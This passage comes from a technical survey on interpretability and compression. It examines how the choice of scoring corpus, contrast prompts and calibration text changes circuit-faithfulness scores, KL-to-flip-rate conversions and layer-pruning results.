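The size at threshold depends on the corpus in the same way. Suppose the circuit above has 1,000 edges, and the next circuit tested has 4,000 edges and a KL of 0.005 nats on easy tokens and 0.4 on hard ones. The 1,000-edge circuit passes on the corpus with 1% hard tokens, but on the corpus with 10%, the 4,000-edge circuit is the first to pass, with an average KL of 0.0445 nats. The size at threshold is then four times larger on the second corpus, even though the model, ranking and limit are the same.

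Both sizes are correct, because compressibility depends on the model and the corpus together. A size at threshold, such as "1,000 edges", therefore means little unless the researcher names the corpus. Narrow text can also make a model look more compressible, because prompts from a single template may use only a few of the model's mechanisms.

Comparing two models on the same corpus is fairer, but the result may not hold on other text. Suppose a second model has a circuit of the same size, with a KL of 0.03 nats on easy tokens and 0.2 on hard ones. Its average KL is 0.032 nats on the easier corpus, worse than the first circuit's 0.020, but 0.047 on the harder corpus, better than the first circuit's 0.109.

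### How KL relates to changed predictions

A KL limit would be easier to interpret if a given KL always meant the same number of changed predictions. Felicio (2026) tested whether it does in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, a study of compression rather than circuits. Felicio ran 802 altered copies of 19 models on the same text as their originals. Most of the copies were made by standard compression methods, such as rounding the weights, setting some of them to zero or removing layers. For each copy, Felicio measured the flip rate, which is the share of positions where the most likely next token changes.

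For one model on one corpus, the flip rate was roughly proportional to the square root of KL:

flip rate ≈ κ √KL

A small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the top two logits in proportion to ε, but KL grows with ε² because its minimum is at zero disturbance. Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed predictions.

The coefficient κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 pairs of a model and a corpus. A KL of 0.04 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3% of predictions change. In the nine models that Felicio tested on the same four corpora, changing the corpus alone changed κ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. κ was always lowest on school maths problems and highest on continuations of Wikipedia text.

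Felicio's explanation is that researchers average KL over tokens before anyone takes the square root. Suppose the chance of a changed prediction at each token is proportional to the square root of the KL there. If every token has a KL of 0.1 nats, the average square root is 0.32. If one token in ten has a KL of 1 nat and the rest have zero, the average KL is still 0.1, but the average square root is only 0.1. The first corpus would then have about three times as many changed predictions as the second. Felicio measures this effect with the ratio

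J = mean(√KL_t) / √mean(KL_t)

where KL_t is the divergence at token t. J is 1 when every token has the same KL, and it falls as the divergence becomes concentrated in fewer tokens. Its median was 0.38 on the maths problems, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few carry most of the divergence, and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text. Differences in J accounted for 70% of the variation in how KL converts into changed predictions (on a log scale).

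KL is still reliable for comparisons on a single corpus. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates (the share of predictions that changed) differed by at least 10%. Among pairs from the same model scored on the same corpus, the copy with the lower KL had the higher flip rate in only 0.2% of cases. When the scores came from different corpora, this rose to 8.1%.

Total variation did better, with an error rate of 0.7% across corpora. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the earlier example, where the circuit continued with "the" instead of "Mary", it is 0.4. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times it for 95% of the copies.

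Before generating a new corpus of Python code, Felicio registered five predictions and then tested them on eight models. The square-root shape and the near-equality of flip rate and total variation held in all eight. The other three predictions, which were about converting KL into changed predictions, did badly:

- Every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve. This failed in all eight models.
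- The ratio of average total variation to average √KL would stay in its earlier range. This held in four.
- J would predict κ to within 15%. This held in three.

The first of these tests was very strict, since only 38% of the original results would have passed it. But the typical deviation from the shared curve did rise from 2.4% to 7.5%, and the largest was 43%. A conversion from KL to changed predictions that works on prose and maths problems can therefore fail on code. Total variation isn't perfectly stable either. In a further test on three new models, one had a flip rate on code of only about 0.91 times the total variation.

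The averaging problem also applies to circuits, because it follows from the arithmetic of averaging any KL over tokens. The coefficients probably don't carry over, because compression usually disturbs the whole model slightly, whereas a faithfulness test ablates most of it, often with values that favour a particular wrong answer. Felicio's explanation for the total variation result assumes that the logits change roughly as they would if random noise were added. Removing layers is the compression method most like ablation, and it produced about 5% fewer changed predictions than the shared curve implied, though only 24 of the 802 copies used it. The data also start to depart from the square-root relation above 0.25 nats, and four of the five Pythia circuits in the previous section are above that level.

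Circuit researchers can count the changed predictions directly, without a conversion, because they run both the circuit and the full model on the scoring corpus. Felicio also recommends counting them directly for compression when both models are available.

### Changing only the contrast prompts

Many scores also depend on a second set of texts, the counterfactual or contrast prompts. In the earlier example with Mary and John, switching to a counterfactual with a third name lowered the normalized KL score from 0.71 to −0.32.

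Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested how much contrast prompts affect discovery. They look for features behind behaviours such as toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user expresses), then use them to steer the model away from the behaviour. Their circuits consist of links between sparse autoencoder features in different layers. A link is active on a prompt if both features are active and they write to the residual stream in similar directions. Its score is

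S = (share of target prompts where it is active) − (share of contrast prompts where it is active)

The contrast prompts therefore supply the baseline for every edge. Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts for Gemma 2 2B fixed and replaced the contrast prompts. The table gives each new circuit's edge overlap with the original, and how much steering reduced the behaviour's score.

| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
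|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| OpenWebText | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random resplit of target and contrast prompts | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

The last row is a control because it changes the sample but not the kind of text. For toxicity, the overlap of 0.36 with Wikipedia isn't far below the 0.43 from resplitting, so much of that change could be sampling noise. The overlap of 0.07 with OpenWebText is much harder to explain as noise. Steering still reduced toxicity in every case, so very different sets of links can have similar effects.

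The wrong contrast prompts made discovery useless for sycophancy. The target prompts are multiple-choice questions, and Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the score can't isolate sycophancy unless the contrast prompts share this format. For example, a link active on every multiple-choice question scores 1 − 1 = 0 against other multiple-choice questions. The same link could score 1 − 0 = 1 against Wikipedia text and take the place of a link specific to sycophancy.

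The result for the new sample of the same kind is harder to explain, because its overlap for sycophancy is about the same as from resplitting but the reduction is only a fifth as large. This is a single draw, so the weaker effect may be due to chance, but the overlap did not predict it.

This experiment is about discovery, and Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that their links only approximate causal influence. It also matters for scoring, because subtracting a baseline removes only what the two sets of prompts have in common. Papers that normalize faithfulness should therefore describe the counterfactual prompts as carefully as the scoring corpus.

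### Calibration text in layer removal

Layer pruning, which removes whole layers to reduce the compute a model needs, provides evidence from larger models that the choice of test can greatly change how damaged a model appears. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT, a method that removes the layers with the least influence on the residual stream. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell gradually as they removed more layers. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, fell sharply after they removed one layer and was near zero once they had removed 10% of the layers.

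Part of this difference comes from the length of the answers. If pruning caused a fatal mistake at one token in 1,000, a one-token answer would almost always avoid one, but a 3,000-token solution would do so only 5% of the time. Average KL per token doesn't show this because it doesn't measure how errors build up.

The text may also affect which layers a researcher removes, because pruning methods score layers on a calibration text, which serves the same purpose as a discovery corpus.

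In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing which layers to remove from three 8-billion-parameter models. One minimizes perplexity on web text, and the other uses how strongly the model favours the right answer to commonsense questions. Using web text mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the model, while using the questions removed more scattered layers. These are the results for removing seven layers after scoring each layer once, with perplexity averaged over three text datasets and accuracy over six sets of questions.

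| Model | Layers chosen using | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing removed | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| | Web text | 21.0 | 59.3% |
| | Commonsense questions | 166.3 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing removed | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| | Web text | 25.4 | 58.9% |
| | Commonsense questions | 7,164.9 | 55.4% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the layers that matter least for answering questions evidently differ from those that matter least for predicting text. Qwen3-8B doesn't show the same trade-off, because the layers chosen using questions gave worse results on both question answering and text prediction.

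Kim and colleagues conclude that the calibration setup affects which layers are removable more than the search algorithm does. They acknowledge that they used only one random seed and that their experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the objective, because they changed both together. Their conclusion also fits Qwen3-8B poorly. When they calibrated on web text and removed seven layers from that model, no layer was selected by all seven search algorithms, so the algorithm clearly mattered too.

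Other papers disagree about how much the text matters:

- *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that one task's training data can be a good or a poor calibration text for another task in Llama 3 8B. Its method scores layers by accuracy, and did worse than a similarity score when a single calibration set had to serve eight benchmarks.
- *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) found that different calibration texts gave comparable results under mild pruning and diverged under heavier pruning. It still concludes that the choice of dataset matters little compared with the number of layers removed.
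- *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that changing the calibration data left ShortGPT's selection of layers unchanged.
- *Ghosted Layers* (2026), which repairs models after pruning, found that switching from web text to Wikipedia changed average accuracy by at most 1.09 points.

These results are compatible if the effect depends on the model, the scoring method and how different the texts are. Web text and Wikipedia are both general prose, so the stability in *Ghosted Layers* is weak evidence about what happens in a switch from prose to maths. Similar accuracy after a repair also doesn't mean that the same layers were removable. The evidence is a reason to test the choice of calibration text in each new case, but it doesn't show that a new text will usually change which layers can be removed.

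### Reporting results for several corpora

The simplest remedy is to report results for each corpus separately. The table does this for the circuit from the start of this section and adds a third corpus. It also gives the KL of the empty circuit, assuming that KL is 0.1 nats on easy tokens and 5 nats on hard ones.

| Hard tokens in the corpus | Circuit's KL | Empty circuit's KL | Normalized score |
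|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.149 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.109 | 0.590 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.307 | 1.570 | 0.80 |

The average KL over the three corpora is 0.145 nats, well above a limit of 0.05, but a researcher could lower it to 0.049 and pass by adding ten more corpora like the first. Reporting the worst corpus beside the average guards against this, since the worst result would still be 0.307. However, adding corpora can raise this figure but never lower it, and it may come from a small, noisy sample or from text irrelevant to the intended use. Readers therefore need to know how many corpora the researcher tested and how large they were.

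The empty circuit's KL helps to show whether a low KL is due to a good circuit or easy text. In the table, the circuit's KL varies by a factor of 15, while the normalized score only falls from 0.87 to 0.80. The normalized score still depends on the corpus. With a threshold of 0.85, the circuit would pass on the first corpus and fail on the other two, because hard tokens make up more of the empty circuit's KL in those two.

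Explaining why the scores differ between corpora requires the distribution of KL over tokens. The median KL is 0.01 nats in all three corpora, but the share of tokens above 0.5 nats is 1%, 10% and 30%. The circuit does equally well on each kind of token across the corpora, which differ only in their proportions of easy and hard tokens. If the KL on hard tokens had also risen, the circuit would be worse at handling the text in the corpora where it rose.

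Researchers could make an average KL more useful by grouping tokens by something that doesn't depend on the circuit, such as the full model's uncertainty, and reporting the average KL and number of tokens for each group. Readers could then estimate the average for a corpus with a different mix of tokens, provided that each group's average KL is similar in the new corpus.

No way of reporting the results determines what the limit should be. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses average KL to check that a compressed model still behaves like the original, but sets no numerical limit. It leaves the limit to be derived from each mission's own validation, and suggests measuring KL on held-out text or text from the mission.

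If the average KL divergence between a circuit's predictions and the full model's is K nats, the average total variation between them is at most √(K/2), as it is for any two sets of predictions. A limit of 0.05 nats therefore guarantees an average total variation of at most 0.16, but only on the text where the researcher measured the KL.
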